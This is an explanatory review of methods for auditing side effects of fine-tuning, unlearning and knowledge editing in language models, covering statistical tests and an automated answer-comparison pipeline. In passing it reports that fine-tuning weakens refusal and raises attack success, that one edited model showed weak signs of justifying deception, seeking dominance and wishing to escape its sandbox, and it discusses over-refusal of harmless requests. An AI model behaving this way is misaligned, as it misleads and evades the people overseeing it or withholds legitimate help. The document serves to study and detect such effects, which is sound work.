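# Auditing the side effects of fine-tuning, unlearning and model editing without the training data

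## What the auditor is looking for and what the auditor has

A large language model produces text by running its input through billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Developers usually change the weights again after the main training ends. They may train the model further so that it refuses dangerous requests, remove knowledge they consider hazardous, or correct outdated facts. A deliberate change of this kind is an intervention, and it turns an original model into a modified model. Because the same weights serve many purposes, an intervention can also alter abilities the developers did not mean to change. An audit for side effects tries to find those alterations. An auditor from outside the company often has neither the data used to train the original model nor the data used to modify it.

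*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for knowledge useful in building biological, chemical and cyber weapons, along with CUT, a method for removing such knowledge. The paper applied CUT to Zephyr-7B, an openly available model with seven billion weights, to remove knowledge of hazardous biology and hacking. Accuracy on the bioweapons questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% that guessing yields, so by that measure the removal worked. On MMLU, a broad exam across academic subjects, the overall score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, and the college biology score from 65.3% to 64.6%. But the virology score fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, about what guessing yields.

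The researchers could see the damage to virology because they had the earlier model, they knew what they had removed, and MMLU happens to include a virology section. An outsider might receive only the finished model and an assurance, more or less true, that its general ability is intact. To find the damage, the outsider would have to think of testing virology unprompted, or of testing some other damaged subject for which no exam exists.

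### How developers change a model

Fine-tuning is more training on a smaller set of examples. For each batch, the training software measures how far the model's output is from the wanted output, works out which way to move each weight to reduce that error, and moves it a little. Nothing in the procedure confines the change to the subject of the examples. Fine-tuning is known to weaken refusal, the trained habit of declining dangerous requests. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), attacks on a model fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples succeeded more than 52% of the time, even when the researchers picked examples that conflicted little with the model's safety training. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) also cites earlier work in which training on one narrow task caused misbehaviour well outside it. Safety fine-tuning can also make a model reject harmless requests, which *Multimodal Safety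 Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification* (2026) calls "over-refusal" and treats as a loss of utility.

Unlearning tries to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain material. The developer supplies a forget set, the examples to remove, and usually a retain set, examples on which performance should stay put. CUT operates on activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes between input and output, and minimises

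$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}.$$

The forget term pulls the activations on hazardous text towards a "novice" direction. The researchers computed this direction by taking the activations for a prompt casting the model as a novice at, say, bioterrorism, and subtracting those for a prompt casting it as an expert. The retain term penalises drift from the original activations on ordinary text, and α sets how heavily that drift counts. For Zephyr the retain set was Wikitext, a set of general Wikipedia articles that did not specifically protect virology. The same thing happened in law. When the researchers had the model unlearn international and professional law, its score on jurisprudence, which they wanted to keep, dropped from 71.3% to 32.4%. CUT is one of many unlearning methods, which *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh,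 2026) sorts into four families: those that raise the model's error on the forget set directly, those that train it to disfavour the old answers, those that steer activations (like CUT), and those that reshape the output probabilities.

Editing rewrites individual facts, such as who is president of the United States. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, describe the usual approach. Certain layers work roughly like a lookup table, in which a weight matrix $W_0$ turns a key $k$ (the activations at the last word of the subject, here "States") into a value $v$ that leads to the answer. The editor first finds a value that would produce the new answer, then looks for a change $\Delta$ to the matrix that installs the new pairs while disturbing a stock of existing keys $K_0$ and values $V_0$ as little as possible:

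$$\min_{\Delta}\ \|(W_0+\Delta)K_0 - V_0\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad (W_0+\Delta)k_i = v_i \ \text{ for every edit } i.$$

Problems appear as edits accumulate. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used an editor called MEMIT to make 2,000 edits to Llama 3, an open model from Meta, in 20 rounds of 100. General language ability held steady in the early rounds, fell fast after the tenth, and was almost entirely gone by the twentieth. An auditor who tested the model after 500 edits would have found little wrong. Liu and colleagues found that MEMIT and a more protective editor, AlphaEdit, both failed after about 2,000 successive edits, but a model that received 10,000 edits in one joint calculation still worked, so the damage came from how the edits were applied rather than from the new facts themselves.

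### Collateral effects, failed forgetting and unavoidable loss

A collateral effect is a change in ability or behaviour that the intervention did not aim at. To make that measurable, write $\Phi(\theta; D)$ for the score of a model $\theta$ on a set of inputs $D$. For inputs outside the target of the intervention, the effect is

$$C(D) = \Phi(\theta_{\text{modified}}; D) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{reference}}; D),$$

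and it counts as real if it differs from zero by more than chance would explain. Gains count as well as losses. The score can track a behaviour, such as how often the model refuses, as easily as an ability. With the original model as reference and the sign reversed, this is the "alignment tax" of *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026), the general usefulness that a model loses to safety training.

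Whether a loss counts as a side effect depends on whether it falls outside the target. *The WMDP Benchmark* describes the loss of introductory virology as over-removal, but another developer might say the same loss was intended. Without a written statement of the target, an outsider can show that accuracy on virology questions fell to chance, but not that the drop was unintended.

Failed forgetting is the opposite mistake: the target survives. CUT had this problem too, since further fine-tuning on cybersecurity text brought back the hacking knowledge in Mistral-7B, the model on which Zephyr is based. A separate literature checks whether deletion has happened, and its use of the word "audit" invites confusion. Tiwary and colleagues define auditability as a check by the provider, who holds both models and the user's data. For each example the provider computes how much log-probability the answer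 has lost between the original model and the modified one:

$$G(x,y) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t\in A}\big[\log p_{\text{original}}(y_t) - \log p_{\text{modified}}(y_t)\big],$$

where $A$ is the set of word positions in the answer $y$ to a query $x$, and each probability is conditional on the query and the words before it. The provider then asks how well $G$ separates forget examples from retained ones, using the AUC, the chance that a random forget example outranks a random retained one. A perfect AUC of 1.0 is compatible with heavy damage to the retained examples, so long as the forget examples suffered more. And that is what the results look like. Of the eleven unlearning methods in the study's main comparison, eight passed on auditability, and seven of those eight failed on retained performance.

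To verify unlearning, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, 2026) train and unlearn models many times. They guess from each unlearned model which batches of data it had once seen, and convert their success rate into a lower bound on ε, which is zero when the unlearned model is statistically indistinguishable from one that never saw the data. Methods without a formal guarantee often gave bounds above 50. These bounds are strong evidence that the data still influences the model, but they don't measure whether the model can still do virology.

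Some loss may be unavoidable, meaning that no method could remove the target from this particular model without it. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that hazardous and benign science share vocabulary and reasoning pathways. An update aimed at one spreads to the other through the weights they share. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested the effect of this entanglement in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six small models on English Wikipedia and used a technique that confines what a model learns about biology to a small group of weights, applying it in a larger share of the training steps from one model to the next. Then they unlearned biology from all six with the same data and the same three algorithms. At an equal level of forgetting, the models with the best-separated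 biology lost about four times less other knowledge under two of the algorithms, but only 1.3 times less under the third, with overlapping error bars. The researchers concede that the training technique may have changed more than the entanglement, but the result makes the model's structure a likely cause of part of the damage. For image generators, *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) derives a theorem in which entangled concepts force a trade-off between robust removal and retention.

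It would be a mistake to let developers freely claim that a loss was unavoidable. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, treats the mixed evidence on the alignment tax as a reason to measure safety and usefulness together instead of presuming that the loss is inevitable. An auditor can rarely prove that a loss was unavoidable, but can sometimes prove that it was avoidable by finding a method that removes at least as much of the targeted knowledge and does less damage to other abilities. In the Zephyr experiments, an older method, SSD, left the bioweapons score at 55.2% and lowered MMLU to 41.5%. CUT produced a lower bioweapons score and a higher MMLU score, so most of the damage SSD did was avoidable.

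### Damage compared with what?

The size of $C(D)$ depends on the reference, and researchers use different ones. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) uses the original model and scores damage by how far the wording of the modified model's answers departs from the original's. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) uses a model retrained from scratch without the forget set, and counts forgetting as collateral only where retraining would have preserved the prediction. The remaining option is a fixed standard, a pass mark on some test. A public exam such as MMLU would suit this. Researchers often use MMLU to check for side effects, as in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026), but mostly to compare scores before and after the modification.

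The choice of baseline can change the verdict. Zephyr's virology score fell 29.5 points from the original model's 52.4%. Suppose, for illustration, that a Zephyr trained without the forget set would have scored 40%. Then 12.4 of those points would come from not having read the material, and the other 17.1 would be harm done by the removal procedure. Against a pass mark of 60%, the modified model fails, but so does the original. An auditor with only the pass mark could blame CUT for a weakness the original model already had.

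Anyone who can query the modified model can test it against a fixed standard. An auditor can get the original model only if its developer has published it, as with Zephyr, or shares it privately. Almost no outsider can get the retrained model, because building it requires the training data and the money for a full training run.

A few public examples exist at small scale. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) compares models of protein sequences, with up to three billion weights, trained with and without viral proteins. Leaving out the viral proteins changed prediction error on non-viral proteins by at most 0.008 nats (the unit of that error), which is statistically equivalent to zero. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) similarly reports that language models trained without biothreat material kept their general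 knowledge. If a model that never saw the hazardous data performs well on everything else, a broad drop after unlearning comes from the unlearning method rather than from the absence of that data. More often, no such comparison is available. Maiwald and colleagues note that nobody knows how Evo 2, a genome model trained without the viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes, would have performed with them.

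Even when a developer can afford to retrain, the retrained model is a less reliable reference than it seems. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, fine-tuned models on the same four datasets in four different orders, then unlearned one of the datasets in the same way each time. The loss of accuracy on school mathematics problems varied by over 20% depending on the order. In a simplified linear setting, they proved that two such models diverge exponentially as unlearning proceeds, so they cannot both end up matching the same retrained model. The result covers methods that use only the forget set, but these include several common ones.

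### What outsiders get to see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of access. The first three build on one another, but the fourth is separate, and an auditor could in principle have it without the weights.

| Access | What the auditor gets | Use in the biology case |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs in, outputs out | Pose virology questions and mark the answers |
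| Grey-box | A partial view: word probabilities, some activations, the model's written reasoning | See a correct answer losing probability before the model's choice flips |
| White-box | Weights, architecture, all activations | Locate the layers that changed |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, documentation, source code, logs, custom fine-tuning | Read the forget set and learn what the target was |

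Usage of "black-box" and "grey-box" varies, so anyone describing a "grey-box audit" needs to specify the access it involves. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, for example, classify access to a model's written reasoning as black-box and custom fine-tuning as grey-box.

In practice, auditors usually have the kinds of access listed near the top of the table. Brundage and colleagues report that at the start of 2026, most evaluators of leading commercial models had the same access as ordinary users, and outsiders rarely if ever saw training data or model internals. Government institutes in the United States and Britain, and the non-profits METR and Apollo Research, had somewhat deeper access in pilots. Evaluators also have little time. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose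 AI, 20 business days is considered appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Open-weight models are the exception, since anyone can download them and have white-box access indefinitely.

Providers sometimes swap in a compressed version of a model when demand is high, or update it halfway through an evaluation, without telling anyone. This matters more for side effects than for most other audits, because a before-and-after difference could come from the compression or update rather than the intervention under study.

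None of these levels specifies whether the auditor also has the original model, and most methods for finding side effects need both versions. Charnock and colleagues list earlier checkpoints, and "helpful-only" versions without harmlessness training, as separate items that a company may or may not provide. A helpful-only version could serve as a rough original for an audit of safety training. An auditor with only the modified model's weights can test it against a pass mark but cannot tell what changed. Question-and-answer access to both versions, without any weights, is enough to detect the fall in virology. An auditor who expects an update can save the old model's answers in advance, but only to questions they have already thought of.

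### Auditing without the data

Here, an audit is data-free if it uses neither the original training data nor the data used in the intervention. The auditor can still run the original and modified models on public text, such as encyclopaedia articles or existing exams, and look for differences. This text is real language about real subjects, but some of it was probably in the training data, and the auditor cannot check how much.

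The auditor can also generate inputs. A program or another model can write the test questions, as in *RippleBench* (2025), which contains questions at increasing distances from bioweapons topics, or an optimisation procedure can build inputs from the audited model's responses. Generated questions can reach subjects that no exam covers, but they may share the blind spots of the program or model that wrote them.

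An auditor who has both sets of weights can compare them directly, without running any inputs. During their 2,000 edits, Zhang and colleagues tracked one such comparison, which measured how similar the strongest patterns in the edited matrix were to the original ones. The similarity dropped sharply only after about round 15, when the model's language ability had already been failing for several rounds.

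A held-out data audit would use real examples from the relevant collections that the intervention did not use. Wybitul and colleagues could do this because they had trained the models themselves. They set aside test articles on biology, on neighbouring fields such as medicine and chemistry, and on everything else, and measured the error on each group before and after unlearning. They also had a model trained without biology, and they stopped unlearning once the error on biology passed that model's level by a small margin, because any further rise meant general damage rather than removal. For Zephyr, an auditor would take research papers from the collection behind the forget set, exclude those that CUT had used and any near-copies, and score both models on the rest, since damage tends to be concentrated close to the removed material. Only someone with the collection and a record of which papers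 went into the forget set can draw that sample.

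## Comparing the written answers of two models

An auditor who can query both the original and the modified model can give them the same public prompts and look for systematic differences in the answers. The narrow version of this task is to decide whether one chosen behaviour has changed, and it rests on firmer statistics than the open-ended version, which is to describe whatever has changed, including things nobody thought to look for.

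### Has this behaviour changed?

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that a regulator could use after certifying a model, if it can reach the model only through its public interface and suspects that the company has since altered it. The regulator picks a behaviour and a scoring function, which gives every answer a number between 0 and 1. For toxicity, the researchers used Perspective API, a classifier whose score estimates the share of readers who would find a text toxic. Scoring the answers to many prompts produces a distribution of scores for each model. The test compares the whole distributions, so it can detect a change that leaves the average unchanged.

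Small changes may not matter to the regulator, so the test has a tolerance, ε. An alarm is evidence that the distance between the two distributions exceeds ε. If ε is zero, any real difference between the distributions counts.

The evidence builds up like winnings in a betting game. The auditor starts with a stake of 1. A small neural network φ, trained only on the scores from earlier prompts, assigns a value to every possible score: high if the score looks typical of the original model, low if it looks typical of the modified one. The next prompt then goes to both models, their answers receive the scores $b$ and $b'$, and the auditor multiplies the stake by

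$$S = \frac{1+\phi(b)-\phi(b')}{e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

If the network detects a real difference, this factor tends to exceed 1 and the stake grows. If the distributions differ by no more than ε, the average of $\phi(b)-\phi(b')$ is at most ε. The average factor is then at most $(1+\varepsilon)/e^{\varepsilon}$, which is never above 1, so the stake is not expected to grow.

This is also why the auditor may stop at any time. In an ordinary significance test, the auditor has to fix the sample size beforehand, because every extra look at the data raises the chance of a false alarm. Here, a theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939 limits that chance however often the auditor looks. In a game that does not favour the player, a stake of 1 has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α. With α at 5%, the auditor raises the alarm when the stake reaches 20, and the chance of a false alarm over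 the whole run stays at or below 5%, whether the auditor stops after 100 prompts or continues to 4,000. A large change ends the test early. For example, if every prompt multiplied the stake by 1.2, it would pass 20 after 17 prompts.

The researchers fine-tuned three chat models with seven or eight billion weights (Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral) on unsafe answers and saved ten checkpoints of each. They then measured how many samples the test needed to detect each change. For Llama 3, it detected even the checkpoints closest to the original in almost 80% of runs within 2,000 prompts, and it often needed only a few hundred prompts for those further away. When the researchers compared each original model with itself using different random seeds, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

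Another of their experiments is closer to an audit for side effects. They fine-tuned Llama 3 on five bundles of ordinary tasks, such as labelling parts of speech or turning data into text, and all five models became more toxic. They set the tolerance to 0.0038, the distance that changing only the sampling settings produces, and the test flagged all five models. The most toxic model had been trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and perturbing sentences. It ended up further from the original than a Llama 3 deliberately tuned to refuse less. Stereotype data may well contain offensive text, so that bundle was perhaps more likely than the others to make a model toxic, though nobody had intended it to.

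The scoring function can measure an ability instead. In a translation audit, Richter and colleagues set the tolerance to the shift caused by adding worked examples to the prompt. When they compared Llama 3 with Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model that translates much better, nearly every run ended in an alarm after only 100 samples.

The tolerance ε is awkward to choose. For two of the toxic checkpoints, the estimated distance from the original model kept rising as the researchers added data, until they had used every prompt in the collection. An auditor therefore has to estimate ε from about as much data as the test will use, or the two values won't be comparable. A more serious limit is that the auditor has to choose the behaviour in advance and have a way to score it. A toxicity test on the unlearned Zephyr model, for instance, would probably not have revealed its loss of virology knowledge.

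### When every pair of models differs

An auditor can compare two models' raw outputs without first naming a behaviour to look for. Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, take a sample of outputs from each model and test whether both could have come from the same distribution. They estimate how much likelier each possible output is under one model than under the other, and combine these ratios into a single distance. Then they pool the two samples, split the pool at random many times, and recompute the distance for each split. If the original distance is larger than about 95% of those from the random splits, they report a difference. The random splitting keeps false alarms at the chosen rate for any sample size.

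The choice of distance affects which changes the test can find. The most widely used one, known as MMD, did best on smooth, broad shifts but poorly on a narrow spike in the data, so the researchers also built a version that combines several distances. For unlearning they favour the hockey-stick divergence, which has a tolerance of its own:

$$\mathrm{HS}_{e^{\varepsilon}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sup_{0\le g\le 1}\ \mathbb{E}_{P}[g]-e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}_{Q}[g].$$

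The function $g$ marks outputs that are more likely under distribution $P$ than under distribution $Q$. The divergence is zero when no set of outputs is more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely under $P$ as under $Q$. At ε = 0.1, this means a set can be up to about 10% more likely under $P$ and the divergence will still be zero.

The researchers tried this on a small image classifier that was supposed to forget ten of its training images, using a model retrained without those images as the reference. At zero tolerance, tests using three of the four distances rejected every unlearned model. They also rejected two models retrained from scratch without the ten images, one with a different batch size and the other for half as many steps. At ε = 0.1, the hockey-stick test still rejected the half-length retraining every time but never rejected a crude unlearning method based on random labels.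 The test correctly detected differences between models, but those differences had little to do with whether a model had forgotten the images.

Their remedy is a three-sample test of whether the unlearned model is closer to the retrained model or to the original. Both retrained models passed, and so did the random-label method. Simplified versions of fine-tuning, pruning and SSD failed. *New framework for auditing machine unlearning* (Ribero, 2026), a post on Google's research blog, presents the method as a tool for auditors who can only query a model. But the test requires a retrained model, which an outsider can rarely get, and it tests for failed forgetting, not collateral effects.

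The two-sample version has the same problem in audits of side effects, where the original model takes the place of the retrained one. The developer changed the model on purpose, so the auditor already knows that its outputs will differ from the original's, and a sensitive enough test will only confirm this. The auditor still needs a description of the differences that someone could check against the stated purpose of the intervention.

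### From answers to descriptions

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated pipeline that writes such descriptions in plain English and tests each one statistically.

The auditor starts with a large public collection of prompts, called a prompt bank. A program converts each prompt into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and a standard clustering algorithm groups prompts whose numbers are close together. Both models then answer the same prompts under the same sampling settings. Clustering keeps the subject roughly constant, so a difference between two batches of answers is more likely to come from the models than from the questions. The models answer in free text of up to 112 tokens (words or word fragments), because two answers may both begin with "yes" and then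 say very different things.

Within each cluster, the researchers set some prompts aside. They gave GPT-5, a strong language model, about 20 of each model's answers to the remaining prompts and told it to describe how the two sets differ in content. The result is a short proposed difference, for example, that the original model gives concrete facts where the modified model stays vague. At this stage the difference is only a guess, because a model told to find a contrast between two sets of text will nearly always find one.

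The researchers tested each proposed difference on the prompts they had set aside. A cheaper model, Qwen3-Next-80B, acted as judge. It saw the proposed difference and a single answer with its prompt, but not which model wrote the answer, and scored from 0 to 100 how well the answer fit the description of the original model. The researchers repeated this between 80 and 400 times for each proposed difference, with half the answers from each model. If the proposed difference is real, the original model's answers should tend to score higher.

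The Mann–Whitney test turns "tend to" into a probability. It works from the AUC, here the chance that an answer by the original model outscores one by the modified model, with ties counting half. For a description with nothing behind it, the AUC would land near 0.5, with random scatter of roughly

$$\mathrm{SE}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{3N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of judgments. With 400 judgments the scatter is about 0.029, so an AUC of 0.588 sits three standard errors above guessing and is hard to put down to luck. With 120 judgments the scatter is 0.053, and the same AUC would be unremarkable. The test expresses this as a p-value, the chance of a result at least that high if the description were useless.

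A correction for the number of tests comes next. One of the prompt banks has 135 clusters and so yields 135 proposed differences. If the auditor accepted every p-value below 5%, two identical models would still produce about seven "findings" on average. Pope and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those reported. The procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and looks for the last one that satisfies

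$$p_{(i)}\le\frac{i}{M}\times 0.05,$$

where $M$ is the number of proposed differences and $i$ the rank. It accepts that one and everything ranked above it. Out of 135, a lone finding would need a p-value below 0.00037, but the tenth in a list of ten needs only to fall below 0.0037. If 41 differences pass, about two of them at most should be false on average.

A difference that passes the test counts as validated, which means only that its description helped a judge tell the two models apart on new prompts. Descriptions often bundle several traits, so a description can pass because one clause is accurate even if others are wrong. The test can also miss real differences. On questions about common misconceptions, GPT-5 sometimes described the contrast ambiguously or the wrong way round, so the judge's scores pointed in the opposite direction and the one-sided test discarded the description.

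Finally, GPT-5 groups all the validated differences into themes. The themes are much easier to read than the differences themselves, but the procedure doesn't test them, and the researchers suggest adding such a test. The calls to GPT-5 and the judge cost about nine cents per proposed difference, or roughly $18 for the 200 proposed from three prompt banks. Running the two audited models costs extra.

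### Thirty-six planted personas

Pope and colleagues tested whether the pipeline could find known differences by creating some on purpose. They instructed one copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a commercial model, to answer as a particular kind of person, for instance a believer in Hinduism, someone interested in acquiring wealth, or a moral nihilist. They did this for 36 personas, four times each. The prompts covered all 36 subjects, but for each persona the researchers counted only the 35 clusters about other subjects, so the pipeline had to identify the persona from those answers. In one example, the "Hindu" copy invoked the Vedas and dharma in reply to a prompt about same-sex attraction, and GPT-5 identified the Hindu outlook from answers like that.

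The pipeline found a validated difference for nearly all of the 35 clusters, with an average AUC of 0.94. A separate model judged whether each description matched the planted persona. It agreed with one human rater in 83% of cases and with another in 77%, and the two raters agreed with each other in 77%. By the model's judgments, the pipeline recovered the persona in every run, and on average 65% of the clusters had descriptions that matched it.

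"Every run" is a lenient standard, since one match among 35 clusters is enough. The 65% figure is more informative, but the rate varied widely between personas. Wanting to influence the world was detected in 88% of clusters and opposition to LGBTQ rights in only 10%, probably because the model was reluctant to play the part. A bigger limitation is that an instruction to adopt a persona affects almost everything a model writes, and the researchers chose these 36 personas from a longer list because they show up reliably in open-ended text. The AUC of 0.94 is far above any average the pipeline reached on real interventions. The experiment shows that the pipeline works on large, pervasive differences, but gives little evidence of how small a side effect it can find.

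### Distillation, ten edits and Harry Potter

The researchers then audited three models that had actually been modified, using three prompt banks. Persona, from Anthropic, contains 1,000 statements for each of 135 traits, and the models had to say whether they would make each one. BOLD, from Amazon, contains the opening words of Wikipedia sentences about professions, gender, race, religion and politics, and the models had to complete each sentence. TruthfulQA contains 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The table gives the number of validated differences, averaged over three runs, with their mean AUC in brackets.

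| Intervention | Persona (135 proposed) | BOLD (50 proposed) | TruthfulQA (15 proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 (0.740) | 25.3 (0.703) | 12.7 (0.707) |
| Ten factual edits | 41 (0.626) | 37.3 (0.709) | 12.7 (0.705) |
| Harry Potter unlearning | 0 | 10 (0.588) | 0.67 (0.578) |

The counts in different rows are not strictly comparable, because the researchers used 120 judgments per difference for distillation, 200 for the edits and 400 for unlearning. More judgments make weaker effects detectable, so the unlearning audit was the most sensitive of the three, even though its counts are low. The AUCs are somewhat inflated because they are averaged over only the differences that passed.

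Reasoning distillation trains a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one, in this case DeepSeek-R1. The modified model's answers stayed on topic and worked through questions step by step, as expected. They also described the model as an AI without goals of its own, favoured human oversight and rejected harmful suggestions more consistently. The researchers suspect that these traits came from DeepSeek-R1, which had been trained extensively on human feedback.

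The factual edits are the most striking case. Pope and colleagues used ROME, an editor similar to MEMIT, to change ten facts in Llama 3. One edit changed the theatre director Abel Seyler's place of death to Tirana, the capital of Albania. Another changed Mohammad Naseem's to Tajikistan, and a third concerned the Kh-58, a Soviet missile. The edits worked by the usual measure, raising success on the edited questions from 36% to 98%. But the edited model kept mentioning Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union in unrelated answers. In one BOLD cluster about actors, the original model listed films and television roles, often with mistakes. The edited model described the same actors as exiles, political prisoners and winners of human-rights awards. The judge separated the two models with an AUC of 0.877.

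A conventional benchmark would not have detected this change. The standard score for Persona compares the probabilities a model gives to "Yes" and "No" as its first word, and the edits moved those probabilities by only 0.015 on average. The edited model agreed with about the same statements as before, but it had begun to answer with rating scales, diagnostic labels and multiple-choice options. The researchers think this habit may come from the question format of the edits.

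They also report "ethical drift", a greater readiness in the edited model to justify deception and seek dominance. The evidence for this is much thinner than for the geographical drift to Albania, though the finding sounds more alarming. One of the descriptions behind it is that the edited model more often treats a sandbox, a closed test environment, as a prison it wishes to escape. The AUC for that description was 0.584 in its own cluster and 0.492 elsewhere, and the second figure is no better than guessing. An auditor should report the geographical drift with confidence and treat the ethical drift as a lead to follow up.

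Unlearning removed knowledge of the Harry Potter novels from Llama 2. None of the 135 proposed differences passed on Persona in any of the three runs, but about 10 of the 50 did on BOLD. The unlearned model more often left blanks, asked the user to supply the missing word, or gave vague or wrong facts about clergymen, musicians and careers in psychology. None of these descriptions mentioned Harry Potter. The published benchmarks may also reflect side effects. Six of the seven scores on the model card fell slightly, with the largest drop from 43.9% to 41.6% on a set of hard science questions, although Microsoft, which released the unlearned model, describes its performance as largely unchanged.

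This finding is real but weak, and it depends on the judge. Pope and colleagues repeated the audits with two other judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5-nano. Across all three banks, the audits found one validated difference for unlearning with Gemini and two with GPT-5-nano, down from about ten. Qwen was the more sensitive judge on BOLD, which may explain the gap. All three judges ranked distillation as the largest change and unlearning as the smallest, but an auditor who had picked GPT-5-nano would have reported almost no side effects from unlearning.

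The appendices describe no control in which the pipeline compares a model with itself. Such a control would show how many differences the pipeline validates when none exist, as the comparison with different random seeds does for the test of Richter and colleagues. The closest substitute is the zero out of 135 for Harry Potter, which is reassuring. But that model had been modified, so the result could mean either that the pipeline produces few false findings or that it misses real differences.

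### Which original model?

Every validated difference is relative to a particular original model, and an auditor who chooses the wrong one will report side effects that the intervention didn't cause. For the ten edits, the original is known because the researchers made the edited model themselves from the Llama 3 base model with eight billion weights.

For distillation they compared the Llama 3.1 base model, also with eight billion weights, with the DeepSeek version derived from it. That is the right pair for measuring what distillation did, but a base model has been trained only to continue text, not to act as an assistant. It rambles, contradicts itself and takes on human personas. Almost any training on orderly, assistant-like answers would probably make it look more honest and more willing to accept oversight. An auditor who started from Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 would get a different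 list, perhaps with losses of safety where this one shows gains. The procedure also differed slightly between the two models, because the distilled model could write up to 196 tokens of reasoning before each answer, which the researchers then removed.

In the unlearning case, it is less clear which original model Pope and colleagues used. They name it only as "Llama2-7B", which Meta released both as a base model and as a chat model. Microsoft's model card describes the Harry Potter model as a fine-tuned version of Llama-2-7b-chat, so the chat model is the matching original. If they used the base model instead, every effect of Meta's chat training would appear in their results as an effect of forgetting Harry Potter. They probably did not, because base and chat models differ greatly in how they talk about themselves and their values, which is what Persona covers. A mismatched pair should have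 produced dozens of validated differences there, and the audit found none. A report on side effects should still give the exact name and version of both models, so that readers do not have to infer them from a null result.

### What the prompts bring out

An auditor using only Persona would have concluded that unlearning Harry Potter had no side effects, while one using only BOLD would have reported a loss of factual detail, even though both applied the same statistics correctly. Controlling the false discovery rate limits false positives among the differences an audit reports, but not the number of differences it misses. Persona's prompts are about values and character, which the unlearning seems to have left unchanged. BOLD's prompts call for facts about named people and institutions, which resemble the facts about named characters and places that the unlearning targeted.

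The choice of prompts matters less when a change is broad. Distillation affected most of the answers in all three banks. The ten edits produced both broad and narrow effects. The rating scales and diagnostic labels appeared in many Persona clusters, while the description of actors as political figures had an AUC of 0.877 on the cluster where it was found but only 0.555 on other BOLD clusters, so an average over the whole bank would have hidden it.

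It is also hard to guess which prompts will be revealing. In the persona experiment, statements opposing LGBTQ rights were among the best prompts, exposing other personas in 87% of cases, even though the persona with those views was the hardest to recover. Statements of conservative politics exposed other personas in only 41%. Pope and colleagues conclude that an auditor should use a broad mix of prompts. This helps, but even a broad mix can leave out the subject that matters. For example, none of their three prompt banks is designed to cover virology.

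Adding more banks also raises the chance of a false finding, because the pipeline corrects for multiple tests within each bank but not across banks. With two identical models, each bank has up to a 5% chance of producing at least one false finding, so an auditor who tries 20 banks and reports only the one that showed a difference may well be reporting noise. The auditor should either apply the correction to all the banks together or confirm the finding on fresh prompts.

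Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested the approach on prompts that weren't chosen to target a particular change. They drew 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and held back another 500 for checking. They compared two methods. In the first, a language model notes the differences between each pair of answers, a program groups similar notes, and a language model summarises each group. The second, which a later section covers, passes the answers through a separate reader model and looks for internal features that one set of answers activates more often.

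For each description they report its frequency, which is the share of held-out prompts on which the behaviour appears, and its accuracy, which is how often the description points to the right model in those cases. These figures matter most for rare behaviours. The researchers audited a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to give risky financial advice, and both methods found that it encouraged harmful actions. The description of its harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%, or 17 prompts out of 500. In a mixed bank of prompts like this one, even a perfect judge would reach an AUC of only about 0.517 for such a behaviour, too low to pass the test that Pope and colleagues use. The behaviour would be easy to detect in a cluster of questions about money, which is a good argument for clustering the prompts.

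Both methods also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a commercial model with no published weights. They revealed undocumented changes in formatting between two releases, which the researchers confirmed by counting. The share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

The harder case was a version of Google's Gemma 2, with nine billion weights, trained to assume that the user is a woman without saying so. Neither method found the assumption. Both found that the modified model gave shorter, less detailed answers and sometimes repeated itself or broke off, and one also found invented facts. For an audit of side effects this is a partial success, because the training was meant to produce the assumption and the loss of quality was the side effect. The result would be much worse if a developer had trained the model to give shorter answers and the assumption were the side effect, since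 both methods would have missed it. Kempf and colleagues went back through the answers and found that the model had never stated the assumption. Few of the WildChat prompts gave it a reason to, and even on those the behaviour was rare and inconsistent. Prompts about clothes, health or family might have revealed the assumption, but an auditor would have to suspect something similar before writing them.

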